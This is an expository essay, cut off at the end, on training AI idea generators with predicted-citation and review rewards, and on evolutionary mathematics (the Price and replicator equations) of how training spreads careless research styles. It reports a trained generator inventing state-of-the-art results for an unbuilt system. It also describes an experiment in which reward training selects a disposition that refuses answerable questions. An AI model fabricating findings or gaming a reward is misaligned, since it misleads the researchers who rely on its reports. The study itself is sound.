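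Papers are sorted into five classes by citations per year since publication, to allow for age. The bottom class contains papers with up to about 0.3 citations a year. The next three classes end at 5, 15 and 40, and the top class contains everything from 40 upwards. The reward model chose the right class 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5 without special training and about 20 percent for guessing. The reward model was within one class of the right answer 90.6 percent of the time, so many of its errors are small. But in a group of four ideas, an error of one class is often enough to change which idea comes first.

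Kale and colleagues first trained the generator to imitate the ideas in real papers, then trained it with GRPO, using the class predicted by a reward model as the reward. They used different papers for the reward model and the generator, to make it harder for the generator to score well with memorised material.

Three GPT models evaluated the generated ideas by comparing each one with the idea from the real paper that had pursued the same goal and deciding whether the generated one was impactful. Across almost 7,500 goals, the share of ideas rated impactful by majority vote was 30.66 percent for the starting model, 26.61 percent after imitation of real papers and 51.66 percent after GRPO. By this measure, the whole gain came from the reward. However, only GPT-4o rated the ideas lower after imitation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 rated them somewhat higher, so by their ratings a small part of the gain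 came from imitation.

All three evaluators accepted more ideas from the final generator than from either earlier version, but they disagreed widely on how many. GPT-4.1 rated 81.80 percent of the final generator's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 accepted 19.90 percent, up from 3.45 percent for the starting model. The 51.66 percent figure is therefore useful evidence of improvement over the starting model, but weak evidence of how many ideas are good.

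Kale and colleagues observe that the trained generator writes more concrete ideas, with named components and clearer procedures. This could be a real improvement, since vague ideas are hard to test, or it could be a matter of style. One of their examples is a proposed system for detecting faked faces. The proposal includes a claim of state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, although nobody had built the system. Evidently the generator's output could still include made-up findings even after findings were removed from the training data.

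### Prediction, publication and experiment

The reward models extrapolate from citations of papers that people wrote to ideas that nobody has pursued, so neither generator earned reward from actual citations to its own ideas. Three signals are easy to confuse: a prediction that an idea will lead to an accepted or highly cited paper, the actual acceptance or citation of that paper, and a positive result when somebody tests the idea.

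Training on actual citations would be impractical, whereas a reward model can score ideas in seconds. Tong and colleagues' generator wrote 32,000 ideas in a single pass through its 4,000 training papers. Scoring them by citations would have meant carrying out and publishing 32,000 studies, then waiting for other researchers to cite them. The steps would also have to run one after another, because the generator needs the scores from one step before it can write the ideas for the next. If each step took two years, 100 steps would take 200 years.

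Experiments can be much faster, at least in computing, but running many of them is expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a generator to propose changes to the way small language models learn. Testing one proposal takes about 45 hours on a specialised processor, so testing the 25,600 proposals in a typical training run would take about 1.15 million processor-hours and cost more than $16 million.

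Lin and colleagues also predicted the experimental result. They gave a language model the records of 100 real experiments and asked it to estimate how much each new proposal would help. Three times during training, they ran some of the proposals with the highest predictions and added the measured results to the records. They needed 200 real runs in all. Without these updates, the predictions eventually ranked proposals worse than chance.

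*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) covers only the prediction step. It describes a model that is given a research goal and two ideas and learns to pick the one that did better in experiments. A reward model of this kind would at least predict test results, whereas the citation judges predict how an idea will be received.

A predicted citation count is very weak evidence of whether an idea is true, because the reward model scores the idea before anyone has tested it. Proposals that a drug improves memory and that it impairs memory might earn the same reward, although at most one of them is right. The score can reflect plausibility, to the extent that plausible ideas have attracted citations in the past, but it provides no new evidence about the drug.

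Actual citations come after an idea has been tested, so they can carry some information about whether it is true. Bogdan found that psychology papers with strong p values now receive more citations, which suggests that they do. But a false finding can be cited for years before a replication fails. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also cites earlier work showing that citation counts and journal decisions reflect the visibility of authors, the prestige of venues and network effects more than the quality of the research. Acceptance comes earlier than most citations, and it also favors positive results because journals prefer them.

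Of the three signals, only a positive experimental result depends directly on what happened when the idea was tested. But in the earlier example with a 10 percent base rate, 36 percent of a careful lab's positive results were false. The signal also doesn't depend on whether the result matters. In Lin and colleagues' setting, the signal is unusually close to the truth because the experiment measures what the proposal is supposed to improve. The result of a psychology experiment on 40 students is much further from the general claim it tests.

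The simulated labs earn points for publications, after they have run a study. Citation-trained generators earn theirs before any study exists, as if the labs earned points for writing abstracts. In the lab model, carelessness lets a lab finish studies faster and get more false positives. A generator gains neither advantage because it does no testing. If training makes its ideas worse, the cause must be the kind of ideas it learns to propose or the claims it learns to attach to them.

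### Reviewers' scores and scientists' ratings

A model can also learn to predict judgements from peer reviews, which arrive within months and which some conferences publish. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a system called CycleResearcher, in which one model writes manuscripts and another scores them. The scoring model learned to imitate human reviewers' scores, and its scores are the writing model's reward. This is perhaps the closest existing match to a lab rewarded for publication, except that the reviewer is a model.

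*AlphaResearch* (2025) instead uses reviews to filter ideas. Its reward model learned from reviews from 2017 to 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and then correctly classified 72 percent of ideas from the 2025 conference. The system keeps ideas that score above the midpoint between the conference's acceptance and rejection scores. Filtering discards weak ideas but does not change the generator's parameters, so the generator would continue to produce them.

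Scientists can also rate ideas directly. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 AI-generated ideas by how much they liked them. Gu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each person's ratings and used it, with GRPO, to train a generator for that person. Each researcher then compared 30 of the resulting ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, without knowing which was which. One researcher preferred the personalised generator's idea in 19 cases, and the other researcher did in 17. These results are encouraging but weak, since chance alone would produce 19 or more wins out of 30 about one time in ten.

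Gu and colleagues took more care than most to reward the content of an idea rather than its presentation. A second model rewrote each idea in neutral language before the reward model scored it. A third model assessed its quality, and an idea lost points if it misrepresented earlier work or presented expected outcomes as established results. The second penalty can discourage a generator from inventing findings, as the citation-trained systems did, but it doesn't discourage proposals for experiments that will fail.

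The same study gives a reason to doubt evaluations that rely on language models. Gu and colleagues also trained reward models on the ratings of three language models, and tested how well each reward model predicted the other raters' preferences. On pairs of ideas ranked by the second PhD researcher, the reward model trained on the first researcher's ratings was right 74.6 percent of the time, while the one trained on Claude Haiku 4.5's ratings was right 45.8 percent of the time, no better than chance. Two people are a very small sample, and the reward models did not all receive the same background material.

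A much larger study supports the same conclusion. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own recent preprints. They collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists. The ratings of three AI judges never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These judges were not the evaluators that Tong and Kale and their colleagues used, and they did not predict citations. But the result makes it risky to assume that scientists would approve of an idea because a language model does.

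Bao and colleagues asked scientists to estimate how probable it was that each hypothesis was true, a rating that the other datasets lack. They trained a reward model on the ratings, and for this question it picked the hypothesis that the scientist had rated higher in 67 percent of pairs, in both biology and social science. They did not use the reward model to train a generator.

A reward based on these estimates would be closer to the truth than one based on citations, but it would still be biased, because the scientists considered hypotheses more probable when they resembled their own. A generator trained on this reward might learn to repeat what the experts already believe. Its hypotheses would then seem to have a high base rate of truth until somebody tested them. The generator might also become even less likely to propose that an effect doesn't exist. Bao and colleagues found that all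 26 AI systems they examined proposed such null hypotheses less often than scientists, who rarely propose them.

Some developers use no human judgement during training. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), the starting version of the model provides the reward by scoring the trained version's answers against a list of criteria. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) derives its training signal partly from blinded comparisons between hypotheses, and its developers point out that the resulting score is a comparative assessment, not the probability that a hypothesis is true. The other rewards based on reviews, ratings and predicted citations do not measure that probability either.

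### The missing error rate

No published study appears to measure the false discovery rate before and after training an idea generator on citations or acceptance, so the lab model's main prediction remains untested for these systems. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) reports a false discovery rate of 41 percent in a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses that an AI system tests without statistical safeguards. But that figure concerns the testing procedure and would also be a problem for a generator with no special training.

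Lin and colleagues came closest to a before-and-after measurement. They ran real experiments on proposals the generator made before and after training, using two kinds of language model. The share of proposals that made the tested model worse fell from 70.4 to 39.2 percent for the more common kind, which writes text one word at a time, and from 59.7 to 7.6 percent for the other, which fills in a text over several rounds.

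In the lab model's terms, each proposal is a hypothesis that a certain change will help. Training raised the base rate of true hypotheses from about 30 to 61 percent for the first kind of model, if we take the measured results at face value. If a lab with a power of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 tested hypotheses like these, its false discovery rate would fall from about 13 to 4 percent without any change in its methods. Reward can therefore make an idea generator's output more reliable when the reward stays close to the result of a good experiment.

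Training on citations could raise or lower the base rate, the share of proposed ideas that are true. It might rise if reward models give higher scores to ideas that fit well with earlier findings, and fall if they give higher scores to surprising ones.

A study could check whether training lowers the share of true hypotheses by taking ideas from the same generator before and after training and having researchers test them without knowing which version each came from. If the tests were perfectly accurate, about 200 ideas from each version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 percent. Real tests are sometimes wrong, so the study would need more ideas or several replications of each. That would be expensive in medicine or psychology but feasible in fields such as machine learning, where a computer can run the experiment.

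## Is gradient training mathematically a kind of selection?

Nobody has measured how training changes an idea generator's error rate, so the best reason to expect the lab model's result to carry over is mathematical. One equation from evolutionary biology can describe both how habits spread among labs and how gradient training changes parameters. In the simplest case, the two processes follow nearly the same rule and favour the same winner. But they differ greatly in how fast something rare can spread, and real language models depart from the simple case in several ways.

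### The Price equation

In 1970, George Price published an equation for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is the trait, such as a lab's effort, and Δθ̄ is the change in its average. The relative fitness w is the number of successors a lab leaves, divided by the average number. The first term, the covariance of fitness and the trait, is the part of the change due to selection. It is negative if labs with more effort leave fewer successors. The second term is the average difference in the trait between successors and their parents, with more weight given to parents with more successors.

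Suppose half of all labs are careful, with an effort of 75, and half are careless, with an effort of 15, so the average is 45. Suppose labs also leave successors in proportion to their publications, which in the lab model are 0.078 per step for careful labs and 0.199 for careless ones. Relative fitness is then 0.56 for the careful labs and 1.44 for the careless ones. If new labs copy their parents exactly, only 28 percent of the next generation is careful, and average effort falls by 13 points, to about 32. The covariance is −13 and the second term is zero. If a methods course made every new lab two points more careful than its parent, the second term would be +2, and average effort would fall by 11 points instead.

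In the lab model, random changes are as likely to raise effort as to lower it, so the second term is close to zero until effort nears its minimum. The term could be large in real labs. When psychologists already running labs switched to bigger samples, the average changed without some labs having to leave more successors than others.

### From selection to gradient training

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, turned this equation into a form that also fits learning algorithms:

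Δθ̄ = Mf + b + ξ

The four symbols on the right stand for a metric (M), a force (f), a bias (b) and noise (ξ). To get from one equation to the other, Frank fits a straight line relating fitness to the trait. Its slope is the force. The covariance in the Price equation equals this slope times the trait's variance, which measures how much the labs differ. In the example, relative fitness falls by 0.0145 for each extra point of effort and the variance is 900, which gives −13 again. With several traits, the variance becomes a matrix of variances and covariances. This matrix is the metric, and it determines how far a given force moves the average in each direction. The second term of the Price equation becomes the bias, and Frank adds the noise to allow for chance.

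The next step is to shrink the population around its average. As the members become nearly identical, the slope of the line through them approaches the gradient, which is the slope of performance at a single point. The variances approach zero, so something else must take the place of M. In the simplest kind of gradient training, it is a step size η that the programmer chooses:

Δθ = ηf

For an idea generator, θ now stands for the model's parameters, and f is the direction in which expected reward rises fastest. The noise comes from scoring only a sample of the possible ideas. Frank counts as a bias momentum, which carries part of the previous change into the next. A pull towards some prior value is also a bias, and GRPO's penalty for moving away from the starting model has a similar effect. Adam, a widely used training method, combines momentum with a separate step size for each parameter,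 so it fits the same form.

The choice of metric makes a practical difference. All labs in the lab model start out identical, so selection has no effect until random changes make them differ. Selection cannot move a population in a direction in which its members don't vary, however much the population would gain. Gradient training starts from a single set of parameters and can move at once in any direction that raises the reward, as long as the sampled ideas get different scores.

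### What the common form leaves open

Frank describes the law as a way of dividing change into parts, "not an empirical hypothesis". The Price equation is true by definition, because w describes whatever growth took place. It would also hold if careful labs left more successors, or if fires closed half of all labs at random. The prediction that effort falls comes from the lab model's assumptions about speed, errors and journals, and a language model in training doesn't automatically satisfy them.

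Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, also has this form. Hypotheses take the place of labs, and a hypothesis has high fitness if it made the observed data more probable than the average hypothesis did. The equation therefore describes both a researcher who learns from good evidence and a field that sinks into error. Whether the process leads towards the truth depends on what determines fitness.

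*Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015) already listed formal connections between natural selection, Bayesian updating and learning algorithms, but described a deeper unification as an open problem. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, doubts that Frank's law fully solves this problem. The law can label the parts of a training method, but it doesn't identify an evolutionary process that would carry out the method. Frank also adds the noise to complete the law instead of deriving that noise from how chance works in populations.

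Grimmer proposes a stricter test, under which a training method counts as a simulation of evolution only if a population of asexual organisms with random mutations could produce exactly the same steps. Stochastic gradient descent, the basic method that estimates each gradient from a sample, passes if every step also includes random noise of a size determined by the mutation rate and the change in the population's variance. Adam passes only after a change to its momentum. The noise in ordinary training comes from the choice of samples, and there is no reason why it should have the required form. By this test, ordinary training only resembles a simulation of evolution.

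Grimmer also describes two earlier attempts to connect specific processes. In 2021, Whitelam and colleagues showed that making random changes to a neural network and accepting them by a rule from physics approximates gradient descent with noise. In 2023, Kucharavy and colleagues derived stochastic gradient descent as a limiting case of a model from population genetics. These results make the comparison more than a matter of notation. But they concern populations of whole networks, whereas the lab model is about which research styles become more common. To work that out, we need an equation for the share of each style.

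### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

Suppose labs that use style i found new labs at a rate uᵢ, the style's payoff. Labs with a higher payoff multiply faster, but their share of the field grows only if they do better than average. If pᵢ is the share of style i and ū is the average payoff across the field, then

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation. The factor pᵢ appears because existing labs produce new labs, so a style with twice as many labs adds twice as many successors. The lab model follows this rule only roughly, because it picks each parent through a contest among ten labs.

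Now replace the field with one generator that chooses among the same styles. It has an adjustable score yᵢ, called a logit, for each style, and a standard formula called the softmax converts these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ)

Gradient training changes the logits so as to raise the expected reward, ū = Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ. A small increase in yᵢ raises pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pⱼ at a rate of pᵢpⱼ. Multiplying these changes by the payoffs and adding them up gives

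∂ū/∂yᵢ = pᵢuᵢ − pᵢ Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

The right-hand side is the same as in the replicator equation. In *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) conclude that a single learner of this kind can be seen as an evolving population of simple, non-learning agents.

However, the expression now gives the speed of the logit, not of the share. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, made the difference visible by writing both rules in terms of logits:

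- Replicator equation: dyᵢ/dt = uᵢ − ū
- Policy gradient: dyᵢ/dt = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

The policy gradient has an extra factor of pᵢ, the style's own probability, because a style the generator almost never chooses contributes almost nothing to the expected reward. Making such a style slightly more probable therefore gains very little, even if its payoff is high.

The natural gradient removes this factor by measuring steps differently. The ordinary gradient finds the best small change for a given distance in the logits, whereas the natural gradient finds the best one for a given KL divergence between the old and new probabilities. Raising the logit of a rare style hardly changes the probabilities overall, so the natural gradient can take a much larger step in that direction. With a separate logit for each style, this exactly cancels the factor pᵢ and leaves the replicator equation. In Frank's terms,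 the two rules have the same force but different metrics.

In a neural network, the logits depend on many shared parameters, so computing the full natural gradient requires inverting an enormous matrix, which takes too much computation for large models. Hennes and colleagues remove the factor only at the final step, where logits become probabilities, and use the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network.

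### Two styles at two speeds

With only two styles, it is easy to calculate how much the extra factor matters. Let p be the share of the careless style, with an effort of 15, and let d be the difference between its payoff and that of the careful style, with an effort of 75. Before rounding, the lab model's payoffs are 0.1988 and 0.0781 publications per step, so d is 0.1207. The two rules become

- Replicator equation: dp/dt = d p(1 − p)
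- Policy gradient: dp/dt = 2d p²(1 − p)²

Under the replicator equation, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) rises at the constant rate d. Raising the share p from 1 percent to 99 percent increases this logarithm by 9.19, which takes 9.19 / 0.1207, or about 76 units of time.

For the policy gradient, the time needed is the change in

G(p) = 2 ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1/(1 − p) − 1/p

divided by 2d. Between 1 and 99 percent, G rises by 216.4, and 216.4 / 0.2414 is about 896. (Payoffs rounded to 0.078 and 0.199 give 76 and 894.) The careless style wins in both cases, but it takes almost twelve times as long under the policy gradient. Most of the extra time comes at the two ends:

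| Share of the careless style | Replicator equation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 10% | 20 | 393 |
| 10% to 90% | 36 | 110 |
| 90% to 99% | 20 | 393 |
| Total | 76 | 896 |

The totals alone don't prove that training is slower than selection among labs, because the units are arbitrary and a programmer could make up the difference by choosing a step size twelve times as large. But no step size changes how the time depends on the style's initial rarity. If the careless style starts at 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, it takes 19 more units to reach 99 percent under the replicator equation and about 3,750 more under the policy gradient.

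This gives a gradient-trained generator some protection against careless styles that are very rare in the starting model, but much less against faults that are already common, such as the invented results that Tong and colleagues' generator was writing before training.

The same slowness makes mistakes hard to undo. Developers may change the reward in an afternoon, but the generator's style can take much longer to change. If the careless style has reached 99 percent when they reverse the payoffs, the careful style starts out rare and needs another 896 units to reach 99 percent.

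Hennes and colleagues demonstrated this with a coin-matching game in which the opponent plays heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails after that. They measured how far each learner's total fell short of what it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round. As the game got longer, this shortfall stayed nearly constant for a learner that follows a discrete form of the replicator equation, but grew for the policy gradient. When they added a third option that always loses, the policy gradient's shortfall grew in proportion to the length of the game, because the policy gradient was slow to abandon one bad choice and rediscover a good one. In three card games with neural networks, their replicator-based method also learned faster than the policy gradient and ended closer to the best strategy. Some of their experiments reversed the rewards partway through the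 game.

GRPO falls between the replicator equation and the plain policy gradient, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantage of a rare, successful style. With large groups and exact scores, the careless share p grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p) raised to the power 1.5, compared with 1 for the replicator equation and 2 for the plain policy gradient. Growing from 1 to 10 percent then takes 36 percent of the total time, compared with 26 percent under the replicator equation and 44 percent under the plain policy gradient. The growth rate also doesn't depend on the payoff difference d, so a style that earns slightly more spreads as quickly as one that earns a lot more.

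### When several styles earn the same

The two rules can also lead to different outcomes. Suppose two styles both earn a reward of 1 and start at 30 and 10 percent, while a third earns nothing and starts at 60 percent. Under the replicator equation, the two successful styles grow at the same rate, so the first stays three times as common as the second. When the unsuccessful style has fallen to 1 percent, the other two are at 74 and 25 percent.

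Under the policy gradient, the extra factor gives the more common style a larger push. When the unsuccessful style reaches 1 percent, the first style is at 95 percent and the second at 4 percent. If training continues indefinitely, the second style's share approaches zero, even though it earns the same reward as the first.

This matters whenever a reward model scores good and bad ideas the same. For example, one style might produce sound ideas and the other ideas that only sound impressive, while both get the same predicted citations. Labs with equal publications would have no systematic advantage over each other. In gradient training, whichever style was more common at the start would tend to take over, so the outcome could depend on habits the generator learned long before it was rewarded for research ideas.

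There is evidence of this in language models. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, trained models on problems with several correct solutions that all earn the same reward. In 14 of 15 comparisons with one model, training left its correct answers concentrated on fewer types of solution. They explain that as a type becomes rare, both its chance of appearing in a sample and its expected effect on the parameters approach zero. The problems were in areas such as coding and algebra, where a program could check the answers, so the effect may be stronger or weaker for research ideas.

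*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) concludes instead that under GRPO, equally rewarded answers keep their relative shares, apart from random drift that eventually favours a few of them. The two analyses disagree because they use different metrics. The paper models training with the replicator equation, which lacks the extra factor found in an ordinary gradient on the logits. Both analyses predict a loss of variety, but the common answer has a systematic advantage only under the ordinary gradient, while under the replicator equation it wins more often only through chance.

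### Shared parameters

All these calculations assume that the generator has a separate logit for each style. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar make the same assumption, with one logit for every possible output. A real language model could not store so many numbers. Its parameters affect many outputs at once, so a change that makes one idea more probable also changes the probability of others. The logit of style i then moves according to

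dyᵢ/dt = Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ pⱼ(uⱼ − ū)

where Kᵢⱼ measures how far the same parameters influence styles i and j. With separate logits, Kᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same style and 0 otherwise, which brings back the simple policy gradient.

Sharing can remove much of the protection against rare faults. Suppose 79 percent of a generator's ideas are careful, 20 percent are careless in a familiar way and 1 percent are careless in a new way, with the same payoffs as before. With separate logits, the new style's logit rises at 0.00095. If K is 0.5 between the two careless styles, it rises at 0.0105, eleven times as fast, because most of the increase comes from the familiar style's above-average payoff. The new style could spread even if its own payoff were below average.

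Training on one kind of prompt can likewise affect answers to another. A generator rewarded for inflated claims in computer science might start making them in medicine, where it has never received a reward. In the lab model, by contrast, a lab's success affects only the traits that its own successors inherit. The replicator equation has no term for spillover between kinds of prompts, so it cannot predict which habits will spread together.

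### Sampled feedback

The equations also assume that every style's payoff contributes to every step, but in practice training uses scores only for the ideas the generator writes. If 1 percent of its ideas are careless, 96 percent of groups of four and 92 percent of groups of eight contain no careless idea. Those groups provide no direct information about how well such ideas would score.

Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) show in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that sampling affects the policy gradient and the replicator-based method differently. To estimate an average correctly from samples, a program has to give more weight to outcomes it rarely sees. The replicator-based method does this by dividing the reward by the probability pᵢ of the sampled choice, so the reward for an idea with a probability of 1 percent is multiplied by 100 when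 that idea is sampled. In the policy gradient, an extra factor of pᵢ cancels this division. The policy gradient therefore moves more slowly towards rare ideas, but its steps are much less erratic.

This trade-off helps explain why a developer might prefer the ordinary gradient. In tests by Morrill and colleagues on two simple control tasks, their replicator-based method generally did best at the setting closest to the policy gradient. At that setting, it nearly matched the policy gradient at catching falling balls but was substantially worse at balancing a pole. Neither task tested the method on rewards that change during training, where it has its main advantage.

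Chance affects labs too. In a field of 100 labs, a style with a 1 percent share belongs to a single lab, which may close without leaving a successor. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar show that, in their model, the noise from small training batches has the same mathematical form as random drift in a small population, and that it shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the batch size. Training with sampling therefore doesn't match the replicator equation, which ignores chance, but it still partly resembles real populations.

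### Clipping

GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one round of scores can change the generator, has no counterpart in the replicator equation. If the rule applied to whole ideas with the usual limit of 20 percent, an idea that made up 1 percent of the generator's output could rise to about 1.2 percent in one round before its reward stopped raising it further. It would need at least 22 rounds to pass 50 percent, however high its reward.

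In practice, the limit is looser. The version of GRPO in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (2025) applies the limit separately to each token (a word or part of a word). The probability of an idea is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token in a 200-token idea becomes 1 percent more probable, the whole idea becomes about seven times as probable without any token reaching the limit.

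Clipping also has no effect if the program uses each batch of ideas for only one update. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the generator being trained is then identical to the one that wrote the ideas, so the ratio of new to old probabilities is exactly 1.

### Payoffs that depend on others

The two-style calculation treats payoffs as fixed. This is reasonable for the lab model without replication, because a lab's publications don't depend on what other labs do. Once labs replicate each other's work, a careless lab's losses depend on how many others test its findings. The replicator equation still works if its payoffs change with the shares of the two styles. But Grimmer's derivation of gradient training from evolution no longer applies, because it assumes that fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are.

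Some idea generators also have payoffs of this kind. In Tong and colleagues' tournament, the same idea earns more in a weak group than in a strong one. If the judge's preferences ran in a circle, with bold ideas beating cautious ones, cautious beating familiar, and familiar beating bold, no style would beat both of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. Hennes and colleagues found that in a lopsided version of that game, the strategies' average shares over time approach the equilibrium under the replicator equation but not under the policy gradient.

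How individuals learn can also change the outcome. Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 learners that met in random pairs. In some populations, learners used the ordinary policy gradient, while in others each learner also accounted for how its opponent would learn. Accounting for the opponent's learning made cooperation more likely in a game where two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, and it reduced the variety of strategies in rock-paper-scissors. Similarly, if researchers anticipate how rivals and hiring committees will react, the result may differ from that of the lab model, even with the same payoffs.

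A reward model that scores each idea separately, as Kale and colleagues' does, predicts the same citations for an idea however many times the generator has already proposed it. Among real labs, a fashionable shortcut may work less well as it spreads, because journal editors lose interest in the results or critics learn to recognise them. But a style that a fixed reward model overrates keeps its full advantage, however common it becomes, until the developers update the model.

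## What are the population and the inheritance when one system is trained?

The replicator equation treats a generator's styles as competing labs, and for many calculations it doesn't matter that there is only one system. But the lab model's result depends on inheritance as well as changing shares. Simulated labs start new labs that copy their traits, so carelessness outlives the labs that practised it. It is much harder to say what corresponds to a lab in training, and the answer affects what happens to minority methods and how far a mistake can spread.

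### What counts as a population

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2009) defines a Darwinian population as a collection of particular things that can evolve by natural selection. Some collections are clear examples, which the book calls paradigm cases, and others are borderline. Where a collection falls depends on several properties, including:

- how closely offspring resemble their parents
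- how much the members differ from each other
- whether one member's success comes at another's expense
- whether small differences between members make only small differences to their success
- whether success depends on a member's own character or on accidents, such as a lightning strike

Godfrey-Smith also points out that we can't talk about heritability or fitness at all unless we know who is whose parent.

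The lab model is close to a paradigm case of selection. Every new lab has exactly one parent and nearly always copies its traits unchanged. The number of labs is fixed, so each new lab takes a place that another lab's successor could have had. A small drop in effort brings a small gain in publications. Whether a particular hypothesis is true is a matter of luck, but a lab's effort largely determines how much it publishes over its lifetime.

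Real laboratories are further from the paradigm, because a student may have two supervisors, learn statistics from a textbook and pick up a technique at a conference. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* notes that living things, by contrast, have one-way relationships of ancestry and descent. The article argues that we could always define "Darwinian" loosely enough to include cultural change, so the question is whether such a definition is useful. The same question applies to a trained AI system.

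### The ideas in a group

With GRPO, the obvious candidate for the population is the set of ideas that the generator writes for one prompt. These ideas vary and get different scores. They also compete, because an idea's advantage depends on the other ideas' scores, and when one idea becomes more probable, others must become less probable. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) treats competition as a core property of the clearest Darwinian populations, provided the competition is over reproduction.

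But none of these ideas reproduces. Once the training program has used their scores, it doesn't use the ideas again, and the generator writes the next group for a different prompt that contains nothing from them. Tong and colleagues made only a single pass through 4,000 papers, so the generator never returned to a prompt for which it had written a successful idea.

The parameter change passed to the next step combines the effects of every idea in the group, bad as well as good. In the forged-photograph example, the training program pushed the worst idea down as strongly as it pushed the best idea up. In the lab model, however, an unsuccessful lab closes without a successor, and no other lab learns to avoid its methods.

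Successive ideas also resemble each other very weakly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 20 percent of a generator's ideas are bold, and that rewarding one bold idea raises this share to 20.1 percent. The next idea still has about an 80 percent chance of being cautious. By contrast, a simulated lab with an effort of 15 almost always founds another lab with an effort of about 15. If we treated successive ideas as parents and offspring, their heritability would be close to zero. Styles persist because the generator's parameters can still produce all of them, including those missing from a particular group.

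*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) distinguishes three nested kinds of model for cultural populations: evolutionary, selectional and replicative. All three track how common different types of item are over time. Roughly, a selectional model explains the changes by how successful each type is, and a replicative model adds that items produce copies of themselves. The sampled ideas fit a selectional model but not a replicative one. In evolutionary search, a program keeps a pool of scored ideas and prompts a model to vary the best ones. Ideas do descend from earlier ideas in that case, but the model's parameters stay fixed.

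### Alice and Bob

A model might also contain several dispositions, each a consistent way of responding to many kinds of prompt. Training could then change how often each disposition appears. In July 2026, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, tested this idea on a model that they had built for the purpose. They describe such a model as a weighted mixture of policies:

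π_w(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, πᵢ is the policy of disposition i, and wᵢ is its weight, the probability that disposition i produces the answer.

Barzdukas and colleagues started with a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, and a set of easy multiple-choice questions. Each question came in two versions, identical except for a label that said distribution A or distribution B. They trained the model to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly when the label is A and refuses when it is B, while Bob does the opposite. Every answer begins with the character's name, which shows which disposition produced it. After training on 1,500 sample answers, half from each character, the model answered as each character about half the time.

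They then trained the model with a reward for correct answers, using only questions labelled A. The reward did not depend on the name, but the model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero because it refused to answer them. When they trained on B instead, the model came to answer as Bob, and accuracy on A collapsed. These figures are averages over five runs.

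If Alice went from giving half the answers to giving all of them, accuracy on A should have roughly doubled. Barzdukas and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to their way of measuring accuracy. They always took the model's most probable answer, which magnifies small differences between the two characters' weights. In preliminary runs that sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy on A rose from 0.30 to 0.60.

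In the preliminary figures, the whole gain in accuracy came from Alice replacing Bob. If Alice starts with half the weight and Bob refuses every question labelled A, an overall accuracy of 0.30 means that Alice is right 60 percent of the time. After training, Alice has all the weight and is still right 60 percent of the time. In the Price equation, the whole gain therefore belongs to the covariance term, the part due to selection.

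The two dispositions resembled labs in that they differed in a whole pattern of responses, and these patterns carried over almost unchanged from one training step to the next. But neither disposition reproduced: there was still only one Alice at the end of training, with a larger weight. It was as if a single lab had taken over its field by hiring more staff instead of training students who founded their own labs.

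Barzdukas and colleagues also show that when training changes only the weights, dispositions behave like the styles under the policy gradient. As with the styles, when two dispositions are equally good, the more common one's lead grows.

The experiment demonstrates what can happen, but Alice and Bob existed only because the experimenters put them there. Barzdukas and colleagues say their construction is deliberately simple and may not resemble failures that arise naturally. They found the same pattern with three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. They also found it when they replaced the labels with two different sets of questions, and when one disposition reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. But they built the mixture first in every version. An ordinary idea generator may not contain such separate dispositions. A habit of overclaiming, for example, could be spread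 across many kinds of response, and training could change the habit itself as well as how often it appears.

### Thirty copies of one model

Evolution strategies look more like a population, because they test many versions of a model, each with different parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used this method to train language models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each round works as follows:

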